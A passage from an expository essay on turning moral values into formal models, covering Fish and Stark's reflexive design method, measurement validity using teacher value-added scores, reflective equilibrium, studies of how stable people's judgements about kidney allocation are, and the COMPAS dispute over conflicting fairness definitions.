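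Applied strictly, the argument from disagreement would rule out nearly everything, because people always disagree about fairness. The housing office still has to give the flat to someone, with or without a program. Selbst and colleagues allow for this by asking designers to compare a proposed program both with current practice and with policies that would make the program unnecessary. They also accept that a designer may have to go ahead where the law requires a tool, as Pennsylvania's law does for sentencing.

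That comparison sometimes gives a clear answer. If a government imprisons people for being gay, a program that identifies gay people equally accurately in every ethnic group is worse than one that doesn't work. Fish and Stark agree that some technologies are so harmful in conception that designing them sensitively makes little difference.

### Four values for modellers

Fish and Stark nevertheless think that many models are worth building. In slides for a talk, Green describes an impasse between people who keep incorporating values into formal methods and people who focus on critiquing those methods. Fish and Stark seek a middle way through reflexive design, in which modellers keep examining their own role in what they make. They propose four "reflexive values" for modellers to pursue as they work, whatever value they are modelling.

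To avoid the portability trap, they propose value fidelity. Modellers should develop a model for one particular setting and keep checking whether it represents the value as people there understand it. The makers of uHelp would have failed this test if they had used the single parents' definition of fairness, balanced give and take, unchanged among volunteers for older people. Fidelity also allows for the idea of values as hypotheses, because modellers expect to revise their interpretation of the value as they learn about the setting.

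Accuracy, as Fish and Stark use the term, addresses the complaint that models depend on proxies. It requires not only correct predictions but also sound data, variables that stand for what the modellers claim they do, and true assumptions about how things work. A court program might predict missed court dates very well and still be inaccurate in this sense, because a missed date is weak evidence of an attempt to escape justice. Selbst and colleagues wonder whether it is often just a sign of poverty, as when someone can't afford the bus.

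The reply to internalism is value legibility. If people know that some effect matters morally, the modellers must represent it in the model or deal with it another way. For example, a road planner who has no good estimate of the extra driving could say so, count the traffic after the road opens and keep the option of closing a lane.

Legibility is probably the most useful of the four, because it lets a model remain partial without giving anyone an excuse to neglect the rest. The advice to widen the frame is different, and it may only add more mistakes, since Fish and Stark point out that the interactions of even two people are extremely hard to model. But they also write that modelling is useless for understanding a system's moral effects unless it deals with outside effects as comprehensively as possible. These claims are consistent only if modellers must think about those effects comprehensively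 but can keep the model itself small. Legibility also helps only with effects that somebody already knows about, so a planner in 1925 who had never heard of roads attracting traffic would have met the standard and still built the wrong road.

Value contestation deals with the claim to neutrality and with the formalism trap. Modellers always take part in the argument about what a value means, even when they think they are only handling data. When they train a program on police records, for instance, they accept other people's decisions about what to record as a crime. Fish and Stark want modellers to look for such decisions and treat them as open to dispute. They don't object to changing the model in response to criticism, so long as everyone understands that the new version is open to dispute too.

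### Equal standing in a hiring market

Their main example of a value that a simple statistic fails to capture is equality as Elizabeth Anderson understands it. Many philosophers have thought of equality as a matter of who gets how much, and in particular of compensating people for bad luck. Anderson argued in 1999 that its proper aim is to end oppression and create a community in which people stand as equals. A benefits office could pay every claimant the right amount and still fail by her standard if it made them describe their private lives to a stranger to prove they deserved the money.

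In a follow-up paper, *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, Fish and Stark (2022) try to capture part of this idea in a model of hiring. A firm offers a candidate a wage, w. If she accepts, she gains w − 1 and the firm gains 2 − w. Their gains always add up to 1, and a wage of 1.5 divides this total equally. If she refuses, both have to take whatever the rest of the market offers.

Suppose the firm and the candidate both believe that she could get only 1.1 elsewhere, and the firm expects to pay at least that much to anyone else. The firm offers 1.1 and she accepts, so she gains 0.1 and the firm gains 0.9. Other firms might have paid her 1.5, but she never finds out, because she has taken the job. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Each side is doing the best it can given its beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs, even though they may be false.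 If every firm believes she can get only 1.1 elsewhere, none will offer her more, and the belief becomes true.

Now suppose the firm offers 1.1 to every candidate. The result satisfies the usual statistical definitions of fairness:

- Men and women receive the same offers, as statistical parity requires.
- Similar candidates receive similar offers, as individual fairness requires.
- Changing a candidate's sex in the data, along with everything that follows from it, would not change her offer, as counterfactual fairness requires.

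The firm doesn't dislike anyone, and no group is less productive than another, so economists' two standard explanations of discrimination don't apply either. Yet an equally able candidate whom firms believed to have other options would get a quicker and better offer. Fish and Stark conclude that the candidate who gets the low offer lacks social standing, and that the unfairness lies in the whole market rather than in the firm's program.

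They think equal standing is hard to formalise, so they define only a blatant failure of it, just as a doctor can recognise a broken leg without a definition of health. This seems promising for other values too, since people who disagree about what privacy is may still agree that a hospital shouldn't post its patients' records online.

The example is weaker evidence against statistics about distribution than it may look. The usual definitions compare candidates with one another, but a statistic could instead compare the candidate's gain with the firm's. It would show 0.1 against 0.9, and someone who believes in fair distribution could object to that without mentioning social standing. The model also represents standing only through pay, so a secretary with an excellent salary whose employer shouts at her every day would appear to be doing well.

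Fish and Stark admit that bargaining over pay is a small part of the relationship. They also say that there can be no hard evidence that the outcome is unfair, and they base their judgement that it is unfair on Anderson's theory or on moral intuition. The model adds an exact account of how low pay can persist without prejudice or any difference in ability, and a reason to look at candidates' beliefs about their options, which a comparison of offers leaves out.

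### Before, during and after design

The 2021 paper turns the four reflexive values into a method with three stages. Before designing anything, the modellers consider who should be on the team. Fish and Stark want the people a system will affect to represent their own interests, because engineers are likely to guess those interests wrongly. The team then asks whether it should build a model at all, and states its goal precisely. If the goal is equality, the team has to say what should be equal, and for whom. An obvious conflict between the goal and the means is a strong sign that the project should stop. For example, a benefits office that wanted claimants to feel trusted would struggle to achieve this with a program that scored each of them for likely fraud.

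A model's designers decide which people, things and events to represent and how to categorise them. These are already moral choices, as when a dataset treats race as a fixed property of a person. The model must also contain the information the value depends on. A model of justice at the Hospital del Mar, for example, would need to cover many patients at once, however good its formula.

Afterwards, the team tests the model's assumptions as well as its predictions, using methods such as interviews and small trial releases. It looks at how users react, including whether they try to game the system. Fish and Stark warn that testing can itself violate the team's values, for instance if people become subjects of an experiment they never agreed to. They also say that this work never ends, because the setting keeps changing. That may be the hardest part of the method to follow. A town that buys a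 housing program five years after its release may find that the team has moved on to other projects and that nobody has the money or knowledge to continue the tests.

### Questions and verdicts

The four reflexive values would help the housing office question its points table, but they wouldn't determine the numbers in it. For value fidelity, the team would ask what counts as need in this particular town. For accuracy, it would ask whether years on the waiting list are a good sign of need, and for legibility, whether families were staying in damp flats to improve their chances. For contestation, it would ask who had agreed to ten points a year. An office that had never asked these questions would probably improve its table by doing so. But two conscientious teams could work through them all and still produce different tables, one giving ten points a year and the other five.

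The four goals can also conflict. A team might add a column for domestic violence to improve legibility, but if its records were patchy, the column would make the table less accurate. Each new column would also make the table harder for the tenants to understand and dispute. Fish and Stark don't rank the four goals, so the team has to use its own judgement.

The method also doesn't exclude bad goals. Fish and Stark describe it as largely neutral between values, and say it can accommodate anything from a complete political theory to an ad hoc list. A team could examine its assumptions carefully while helping a landlord keep poor families out. The families would object if they were on the team, so most of the protection against bad goals comes from who takes part.

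So it matters who decides when team members disagree. Fish and Stark raise this question and answer that such conflicts need the same old-fashioned political processes as any other decision about people's lives. They are probably right that modellers have no special way of settling political disputes. But they give no voting rule or right of veto, so a council could let tenants join the team, overrule them on every point, and still follow the method.

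Bringing in more people may also increase disagreement. *Bringing Religious Values Into Design* (2025) compares how theologians and engineers chose design patterns to embody principles of Catholic social teaching. Participants had a handout explaining the principles, and the one on the life and dignity of the human person, for example, included putting people before profit. Even so, the study suggests that both experience with a value system and professional training can affect how people put a value into a design. A mixed team can therefore expect several sincere readings of the same sentence, and someone will have to choose between them. Selbst and colleagues warn that researchers may become "accidental kingmakers" by listening mainly to groups they already know.

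A team has to state its goal in advance, but it also has to treat its reading of the value as a hypothesis, and Fish and Stark expect it to keep working out its goals while it designs the model. An honest team will therefore sometimes change its definition after seeing results, as the imagined mutual-aid community did, but a dishonest team can do the same to make its system look fair and give a similar explanation. Selbst and colleagues describe a related pattern in the history of technology, where people declare a problem solved by redefining it to suit the solution they already have.

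The method has no test to tell these cases apart, but a team could add one without much effort. It could publish its original definition, record each change and the reason for it, and report how the system performs under both the old and new definitions. Medical researchers deal with a similar temptation by registering what they will measure before a trial begins. It would help more if someone outside the team had to approve each change, preferably someone a bad change would harm. The mutual-aid community would pass easily, since the members the app had blocked would readily approve.

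### Use of the method since 2021

Fish and Stark say their method grew out of their own attempts to translate values into formal models, and they call for pilot projects to test it. No team appears to have published an account of following all three stages of the method. The 2022 paper on hiring uses the idea of value legibility to criticise existing definitions of fairness, but it is a thought experiment about an imaginary market. It shows that at least one neglected idea of equality can be partly formalised, though it does not show whether the method helps a working team.

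The five traps have been easier for practitioners to adopt. Nolan's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems*, on a UNICEF site, turns them into practical questions, such as whether the outcome a system predicts is only a proxy for the one its makers want. This suggests that people find the traps useful, but it doesn't show that projects using them turn out better.

Researchers could run a fair trial of Fish and Stark's method by asking several teams to each build a points table for the same housing office, with half using the method and half working as they normally would. The tenants could then judge the tables without knowing which team had made which. They might well disagree about which table was fairest, and the organisers would then have to decide whose judgement to count before they could say whether the method had worked.

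## Whether a model can be checked against the value it stands for

The organisers have no perfectly fair table to compare their housing tables with. A shopkeeper can test her scales with a one-kilogram weight, but there is no standard unit of fairness or need. Social scientists have long had the same problem with intelligence and poverty, and have developed ways to test a measure without a standard to compare it with. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) argue that computer scientists should use these methods too.

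Anyone who measures a construct has to assume some link between it and what people can observe. Jacobs and Wallach propose stating these assumptions and testing them. The tests cover reliability (whether a measure gives the same result again when nothing has changed) and validity (whether the result is right).

### A score for good teaching

Many American school districts score their teachers with "value-added" models, which estimate how much each teacher contributes to her pupils' progress. In one model from EVAAS, a widely used system made by the software company SAS, a pupil's test score is the district average plus the effects of her present and past teachers, each multiplied by that teacher's share of the teaching. Suppose the average is 60 and last year's teacher had an effect of +2. This year, one teacher with an effect of +4 taught three quarters of the lessons, and another with an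 effect of −4 taught the rest. The pupil's predicted score is 60 + 2 + 3 − 1 = 64. In practice the effects are unknown, so the program estimates them from many pupils' scores, treating each teacher as average until the evidence suggests otherwise.

The obvious way to check reliability is to score the same teacher twice. Jacobs and Wallach cite Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, who got 6 out of 100 from a value-added model one year and 96 the next. A score can change because the teacher did, but hardly anyone improves that much in a year. One case doesn't show how common such jumps are. A steady score wouldn't be enough either, since a score based on teachers' shoe sizes would be steady without measuring how well they teach.

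Face validity, one of seven kinds of validity, is whether the results look plausible. Pupils' marks are related to teaching, so many of the scores will look plausible, but Clifford's two scores can't both look plausible.

Content validity is whether the measure covers the whole of what it is supposed to measure, and it has three parts:

- The modellers have to say which understanding of the construct they mean. Jacobs and Wallach treat teacher effectiveness as fairly uncontested, which seems generous, since some parents want a teacher who gets children through exams and others want one who makes them like reading.
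- The measure should include the right ingredients and no others. A teacher who gets a frightened boy to speak in class earns nothing for it unless his marks go up.
- The measure should combine the ingredients correctly. EVAAS adds teachers' effects together, but a good algebra teacher may achieve little with pupils whom nobody taught fractions.

A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing that people already have reason to trust. The teacher Sarah Wysocki got a low value-added score that conflicted with excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents. But agreement can mislead, because two scores based on the same exams will tend to agree even if the exams are poor.

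A measure lacks discriminant validity if it accidentally captures something other than what it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach cite a finding by Amrein-Beardsley and Geiger that EVAAS gave consistently lower scores to teachers in schools with more poor pupils, non-white pupils, English learners and pupils in special education. Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that the scores reflect the pupils' disadvantages than that better teachers avoid those schools.

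A measure has predictive validity if it predicts related things that are not part of its formula. If EVAAS measures good teaching, pupils of high-scoring teachers might be more likely to stay in education after they can legally leave. This is a harder test than the usual one in machine learning, in which a program predicts held-back examples of the same kind as those it trained on. Hypothesis validity is similar, but concerns whether the measure supports claims of wider interest about the construct, such as that most teachers improve in their first few years. Jacobs and Wallach doubt that EVAAS's erratic scores would support many such claims.

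Finally, consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure. Some districts have fired teachers over low scores, some schools have manipulated their scores, and the scores have given teachers a reason to drill pupils for the test. Jacobs and Wallach follow the psychologist Samuel Messick in counting such effects as part of validity, partly because a measure can change how people understand the construct.

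Consequential validity makes support part of the test for fit. The model that predicts how much a leaked secret would hurt someone would lack consequential validity if a blackmailer used it, although its predictions would be as accurate as in the hospital. It seems clearer to judge fit and support separately, while accepting that bad effects are often the first sign of bad fit. The drilling, for instance, draws attention to how much of teaching the exams leave out.

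Jacobs and Wallach describe validity as a matter of degree that people support by argument, with no point at which a model finally passes. The model can therefore be compared with everything else people know about teaching, which is independent of the model but not of their ideas about what good teaching is. When Wysocki's score conflicted with her principal's judgement, either could have been wrong. The tests can reveal the conflict, but someone who understands teaching has to decide which to believe.

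### Measuring the wrong thing well

A measure could do well on nearly all these tests and still miss what matters. Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron (2016) make this objection in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, a paper on well-being research. Psychologists in this field often use short questionnaires. The Satisfaction with Life Scale, for example, asks people to rate their agreement with five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life", from 1 to 7. Researchers validate such a scale mainly by checking that its results match expectations, for instance that each person's answers are consistent with one another and with what their friends report.

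Suppose a woman has learned since childhood not to expect schooling, money of her own or any say in whom she marries. On a life-satisfaction scale, she reports that she is satisfied, and she gives the same answer a month later. Her sister agrees that she is satisfied, and the woman sleeps well and smiles a lot. These are the correlations the researchers hoped for. But if well-being includes freedoms she has never had, the scale has measured her well-being badly, even though it has measured her contentment very accurately. Another correlation won't settle whether the scale measures well-being, because the dispute is about what the correlations are evidence of.

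Alexandrova and Haybron think construct validation is defensible in principle, as a way of weighing many kinds of evidence against one another. They object that, in practice, researchers concentrate on correlations and avoid theories of what well-being is, although these theories are part of the evidence.

Jacobs and Wallach can accept much of this, since their test of content validity requires modellers to state which understanding they are using. Bringing in philosophy won't produce a single approved scale, because philosophers disagree about well-being too. But it would at least make researchers state their assumption that well-being is satisfaction, so that someone could object on the woman's behalf.

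### Does the construct have to exist?

Some psychologists require more than agreement among different kinds of evidence. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Denny Borsboom and two colleagues argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A mercury thermometer meets this standard because a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand. The teacher score would meet it only if teachers really differ in something called effectiveness and that difference affects their pupils' marks.

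Michael Kane, an expert on educational testing, holds that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a test's results. The 2014 American Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing take a similar view. On this account, a town's points table for housing could be valid even if need is not a single quantity that people have the way they have a temperature. Damp walls and violent husbands are real, but "need" may only be a name for the various claims the town has decided to put first.

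A score can predict well without capturing anything real. If head teachers give the keenest pupils to the teachers with the highest scores, for example, those teachers will go on getting high scores whether or not they teach better. This is a problem for the argument that constructs are real because measures of them work. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that children who were good at judging pitch also tended to be good at judging brightness and weight, and concluded that the children differed in a general intelligence. Someone might argue likewise that a fairness score must have captured something real if it predicts which employees will resign.

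Neither view is quite enough for a modeller. The realist's condition is hard to apply to values, because people who agree that a dismissal was unfair can disagree about whether unfairness exists in the required sense or causes anything. Kane's condition is easier to meet, but meeting it proves less. A test that picks out job applicants who won't complain about unpaid overtime may be valid for that use, but it doesn't match any value worth having. Validity for a use is close to Lusk and Elliott's adequacy for purpose, so somebody still has to ask whether the purpose is good.

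Many checks don't depend on whether values exist independently of what people think. For example, a formula for fairness that gives the same result whether an employer fired a woman for stealing or for her sex has missed something that matters to fairness.

### Reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers have a method for checking principles when no outside standard is available. John Rawls, whose early proposal inspired Delphi, named it reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People compare their general principles with their judgements about particular cases, and where the two conflict, they change whichever they have less reason to keep. They continue until the two agree, and start again if a new case creates a conflict.

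Suppose a hospital committee starts with the principle of giving a kidney to whoever will gain the most years of life. It then compares a patient who would gain 20 years and joined the waiting list last month with one who would gain 19 and has waited seven years. Everyone prefers the second patient, so the committee adds waiting time to the principle. Then a member points out that patients with good doctors get onto the list earlier. The committee now has a reason to doubt both its new principle and its judgement about the second patient.

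A formal model is useful here because it produces verdicts on thousands of pairs that no committee would have thought of. Members can search these for verdicts they can't accept. For example, readers of Osman and d'Inverno's formula can notice that it rewards the member who asks for the most help.

Reflective equilibrium is usually criticised as circular, because it uses judgements to test principles and those principles to correct the judgements. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that making beliefs consistent doesn't make them credible if none of them was credible initially. For example, villagers who despise Roma could reach a stable equilibrium in which their principles and judgements were equally hostile.

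Norman Daniels's answer, also from 1979, was wide reflective equilibrium, in which people also have to consider rival moral theories, the arguments for them and what is known about human beings and societies. The villagers would have to reconcile their verdicts with evidence about how Roma live and with theories that give no weight to ancestry. This should work fairly well against prejudices that rest on false beliefs, but less well against villagers who know the facts and are hostile anyway.

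The history of the thermometer suggests that a measure can become reliable even if it starts out circular. Inventors had little to test thermometers against except the feeling of warmth, yet people now trust thermometers over that feeling. But different kinds of thermometer came to agree closely, and careful people's moral judgements may not. The charge of circularity is therefore partly right, since reflective equilibrium is good at finding conflicts among people's beliefs but poor at finding a mistake they all share.

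The method also works only if judgements stay stable long enough to test a model against them. Some researchers have studied whether they do, using decisions about who should get a kidney.

### Turning public judgements into priorities

Some patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but isn't a match. In a kidney exchange, these pairs swap donors, and a computer works out who should swap with whom. Sometimes it finds two sets of swaps that would help the same number of patients. Suppose a patient with type A blood has a type B donor, and two patients with type B blood each have a type A donor. The first patient can swap with either of the others, but one of them will be left without a kidney. Without a rule for breaking such ties, the choice depends on details of the software.

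In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used the public's judgements to break these ties, but never let a priority reduce the total number of transplants.

First, the researchers asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four things about patients that a policy for the kidney waiting list morally ought to consider, and four that it ought not to. The factors with the most support were age (80 responses), health-related behaviour such as drinking (53), and general health (44). Dependents came fourth with 18, and the researchers kept only the first three. They acknowledge that their instructions gave age as an example, which probably raised its total.

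They then gave each of the three attributes two values, which made eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people saw all 28 pairs and chose who should get the kidney in each. Participants chose a healthy 30-year-old who had rarely drunk alcohol in 94.0% of the comparisons that included that profile. The figure was 56.1% for a 70-year-old who was otherwise the same, and 43.5% for a 30-year-old who had drunk heavily and was in remission from skin cancer. From these choices the researchers estimated a weight for each kind of patient, using the sort of scoring that developers use in reward models.

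In simulated exchanges, the exact weights made little difference, but the order they produced considerably raised or lowered the chances of patients in pairs whose blood types are hard to match.

Freedman and colleagues call this a proof of concept and say that a real exchange would need to involve doctors, policymakers and patients. Content validity is its obvious weakness by Jacobs and Wallach's tests. The first survey recorded only what people thought of unprompted. When later researchers asked 20 people directly about dependents, 12 gave reasons for counting them. The surveys also described a waiting list, and people might think differently about an exchange, in which every patient brings a donor.

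*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) raises a different problem. The algorithm always saves the kind of patient with the higher score, even if the public only slightly prefers that kind.

### Asking the same question again

Freedman and colleagues asked each question once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated questions to the same people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them. The researchers excluded anyone who answered fewer than half the questions, which left 19 of the 30 people recruited for the paper's first study and 52 of the 82 recruited for its second.

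The researchers counted how often each person gave their more common answer to a repeated pair. In the second study, where the repeated pairs came up twice a session, people did so between 99.0% and 99.6% of the time for three easy pairs and between 85.8% and 87.9% of the time for three hard ones. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

These figures slightly overstate how consistent people are. Someone who picks patient A 86% of the time will give different answers about 24% of the time when asked twice (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). If a survey asks only once, researchers can't tell whether they got the person's usual answer.

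People seem more likely to have changed their answers because they found the decision close than because they were rushing or not paying attention. They took longer over the unusual answers (on one of the hard pairs, an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1), and they changed more often when their other choices implied that they rated the two patients about equally.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all pairs of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed 79.6% of the time on average, and models of two different people agreed 73.4%. This small gap is weak evidence that people agree with themselves hardly more than with strangers, because the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, while the models of one person were each trained on a single session, which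 makes them less accurate. Even when the researchers simulated someone who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions agreed only 88.6% of the time. If the fixed rule was about as easy to learn as a real person's, people's inconsistency accounts for at most about 9 of the 20 points by which models of the same person fell short of full agreement.

A larger study has since found much the same. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. They described each patient by eight features, including years of life gained, child dependents, past drinking and violent crimes. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the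 pair involved more trade-offs.

The upper figure reflects more inconsistency than it seems to. Someone who tossed a coin every time would seem to have a usual answer just by luck, and would depart from it only 34% to 38% of the time over the six to ten repetitions in this study. On the hardest pair, the average person was therefore a little over halfway from perfect consistency to tossing a coin.

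### Asking people for their reasons

Repeated choices show that people change their answers, but not why they do. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public in 2024. They asked each person which facts about a patient should count, and had them choose between the patients in three pairs and explain their choices aloud. Two of the pairs were hard ones from Boerstler and colleagues' study, and the interviewees split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

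Many people felt that adding up weighted features best described their thinking, but they couldn't give the weights. Their explanations often didn't fit this method. Half of them used thresholds or something similar. One person thought it mattered a great deal whether a patient had children, but not whether they had one or two, because losing a parent is terrible either way. Two people counted dependents only if the children or the patient were young, so the weight of one feature depended on another.

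A model with fixed weights would misrepresent the first of these people. Suppose she thinks that having any children is worth as much as six extra years of life, and that a second child adds nothing. A straight line fitted to those three points (0, 6 and 6 years for zero, one and two children) rises by 3 years per child. The model would therefore put a father of two ahead of a father of one who stood to gain two more years of life, whereas she would choose the father of one. The error comes from the model's form rather than from any inconsistency in her judgements, so asking her the same question twenty times wouldn't reveal it.

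Four of the 20 interviewees changed an opinion while explaining it. One said that the hours a patient could work after the operation shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some of these wanted more information about the patients. The sample is small, and people's explanations may not match their real reasons. Still, the interviews reveal parts of people's reasoning that a list of their choices would leave out.

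### Noise, learning or no settled value

The changes could be noise, because someone was tired or misread a number. If so, the person has a settled view, and a modeller can find it by asking several times. Noise matters less when a modeller pools many people's answers. If 70% of people favour patient A and everyone gives the wrong answer 14% of the time, A still gets about 64% of the votes. Such noise narrows the gaps between patients without reversing them, and in Freedman and colleagues' simulations only the order mattered. But in one of Boerstler and colleagues' hard pairs, patient A got 52.9% of the choices, which is too narrow a lead to base a policy on when people depart from their usual answers about 14% of the time.

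People may instead be learning what they think. The interviewee who came to see working hours as a sign of a good life had a reason for changing her mind, so a modeller should use her later answer, because averaging it with the earlier one would give a view she never held.

There may instead be no settled value to model. A person who finds two patients equally deserving may choose either on a given day, even though her underlying view could be stable. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice still matters to the patients. Someone else may have no view until a researcher asks for one, and then form a new one each time. Asking this second person more questions wouldn't help, because the survey would be creating the answers it was supposed to record.

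In the larger study, Keswani and colleagues grouped 404 people by whether their answers were steady and whether the models fitted to their sessions were. The 196 people with steady answers tended to rely on fewer features over time. The researchers say this could mean that these people had worked out what mattered most to them, or that they were tired and taking a short cut. The choices would look the same in both cases, but a modeller should update the model to reflect the change only in the first.

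Another 153 people were unsteady in both respects, and the weights in their models shifted a great deal. Some shift would appear even if their values stayed the same, because a model fitted to 60 partly random answers will have different weights each time. The measure of shift adds up these differences from each session to the next, so it can never go down. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steadiest one. For most of the sessions used for training, the errors for this group also grew over time, which suggests some real change as well as noise.

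A simple next step would be to show people their conflicting answers and ask which they stand by. Someone might reply that she had misread the question, that she hadn't thought about the children the first time, or that she can't decide. None of the three studies did this with repeated answers, although Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out such inconsistencies and asking people to explain them.

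All three studies also relied on hypothetical decisions by members of the public, and a transplant surgeon or someone on dialysis might judge more consistently. Even inconsistent judgements don't prove that there is no right answer. The people who guessed the weight of the ox might have guessed differently the next day even if its weight hadn't changed.

### What would count as a successful check

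People who favour written definitions would want to go through a kidney formula's results with those it affects. Osman and d'Inverno would probably count the check a success if patients and doctors saw the formula applied to cases they had chosen and wanted no changes. A committee seeking reflective equilibrium would look for much the same, but would be more willing to conclude that the formula was right and the patients were wrong.

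Developers who learn values from people's judgements usually test a model by how accurately it predicts judgements in new cases. The kidney studies show that this accuracy has a limit. If a person gives her usual answer to a hard pair 86% of the time, no model that always gives the same answer can match her more often than that. A score of 86% may therefore be the best possible, and a score of 95% is reason to suspect that the test was easy. Edelman and colleagues, who want thick models, would also check that the predictions were based on the right reasons, for example that the model ranked a patient higher because she had children and not because parents in the data happened to be younger.

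JafariNaimi and her colleagues would expect a hospital to try out the priorities, see what happened to its patients, and revise its idea of need as well as the formula. They would accept a good result as a reason to carry on for now. McDowell would trust a wise and experienced doctor to recognise that the verdicts were right, but he would deny that she could write down a test that someone without her judgement could apply.

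Fish and Stark's method tests a model's assumptions as well as its output. It is close to Jacobs and Wallach's approach, and it could expose most of the faults in the teacher score.

Green and Viljoen would consider any check that covered only the ranking insufficient. Even if the formula put every patient on the list in the right order, the list would still omit a woman whose doctor never referred her for a transplant.

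## What conflicting definitions of fairness show

Two careful checks of the same program can disagree even if neither contains a mistake. The best-known case is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program that many American courts use to score defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. In 2016 journalists and its maker, Northpointe, tested it for racial bias on the same data and reached opposite conclusions. Researchers then proved that hardly any score could have satisfied both sides. People still disagree about whether this proof is a success for formal definitions of fairness or evidence of their failure.

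### The dispute over COMPAS

In Broward County, Florida, judges use the scores mainly when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 and looked for new arrests over the following two years. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, they treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Their counts give these figures, in which "flagged" means scoring 5 or more:

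| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Share not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica thought the program was biased because black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged as higher risk. Critics replied that a score of 5 was too low a cut-off, but the gap was even wider when the journalists counted only scores of 8 or more.

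In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the charge of racial bias, pointing out that about the same share of flagged defendants of each race reoffended. Other researchers found that COMPAS was also calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race.

The two sides were answering different questions. A judge wants to know how likely a flagged defendant is to reoffend, while a defendant who isn't going to reoffend wants to know how likely the program is to flag him anyway. ProPublica made this point when it replied that Northpointe's customers are mainly judges and that a wrongly flagged defendant sees things very differently.

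Both sides also treated a new arrest as proof of a new crime. Jacobs and Wallach object that some people who are arrested are innocent and some crimes lead to no arrest. Suppose 40% of defendants in each of two districts commit another crime, and the police arrest three quarters of them in one district and half in the other. The recorded rates will be 30% and 20%. A score that predicts arrests perfectly will make the first district look more dangerous, and neither side's measure will reveal the mistake.

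### Why no score could satisfy both sides

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, traced the dispute to an equation that holds for any group of people:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the program doesn't flag.
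- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it does flag.

Northpointe's standard, predictive parity, requires the same positive predictive value in both groups. ProPublica's standard, error-rate balance, requires the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in both groups.

The equation follows from counting people. If half of a group of 2,000 people reoffend, a program with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 flags 70% of the 1,000 reoffenders, or 700 people. Since 80% of its flags are right, it wrongly flags one person for every four it flags correctly, or 175 people. There are 1,000 non-reoffenders, so the false positive rate is 17.5%.

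In another group of 2,000, only 20% reoffend, but the PPV and the FNR are the same. The program flags 280 of the 400 reoffenders and wrongly flags 70 of the 1,600 non-reoffenders, so the false positive rate is only 4.4%. A non-reoffender in the first group is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the second, although the program finds the same share of reoffenders in both groups and a flagged person is equally likely to reoffend in either.

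The court could make the false positive rates equal by flagging another 210 people in the second group who would not reoffend, which would raise that group's rate to 17.5%. But a flag would then be right 80% of the time in the first group and 50% of the time in the second. The court could instead keep the PPV at 0.8 in both groups and flag far fewer people in the first group, but to lower that group's false positive rate to 4.4%, it would have to miss 82.5% of the group's reoffenders.

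The same arithmetic accounts for most of the gap that ProPublica found. If COMPAS had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as for black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for black defendants.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a processing error left too many reoffenders in ProPublica's dataset, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. If those rates stayed exactly the same, however, the equation implies that about 52% of flagged defendants reoffended, not 61%, which makes a COMPAS flag look less reliable than either side had thought.

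The conflict in Chouldechova's result disappears if the groups have equal base rates. It also disappears if the program never flags anyone wrongly, because every group then has a PPV of 1 and a false positive rate of 0.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem about three conditions on scores that express a probability. The scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The average score of reoffenders must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of non-reoffenders.

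The proof is short. Call the average score of non-reoffenders x and that of reoffenders y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

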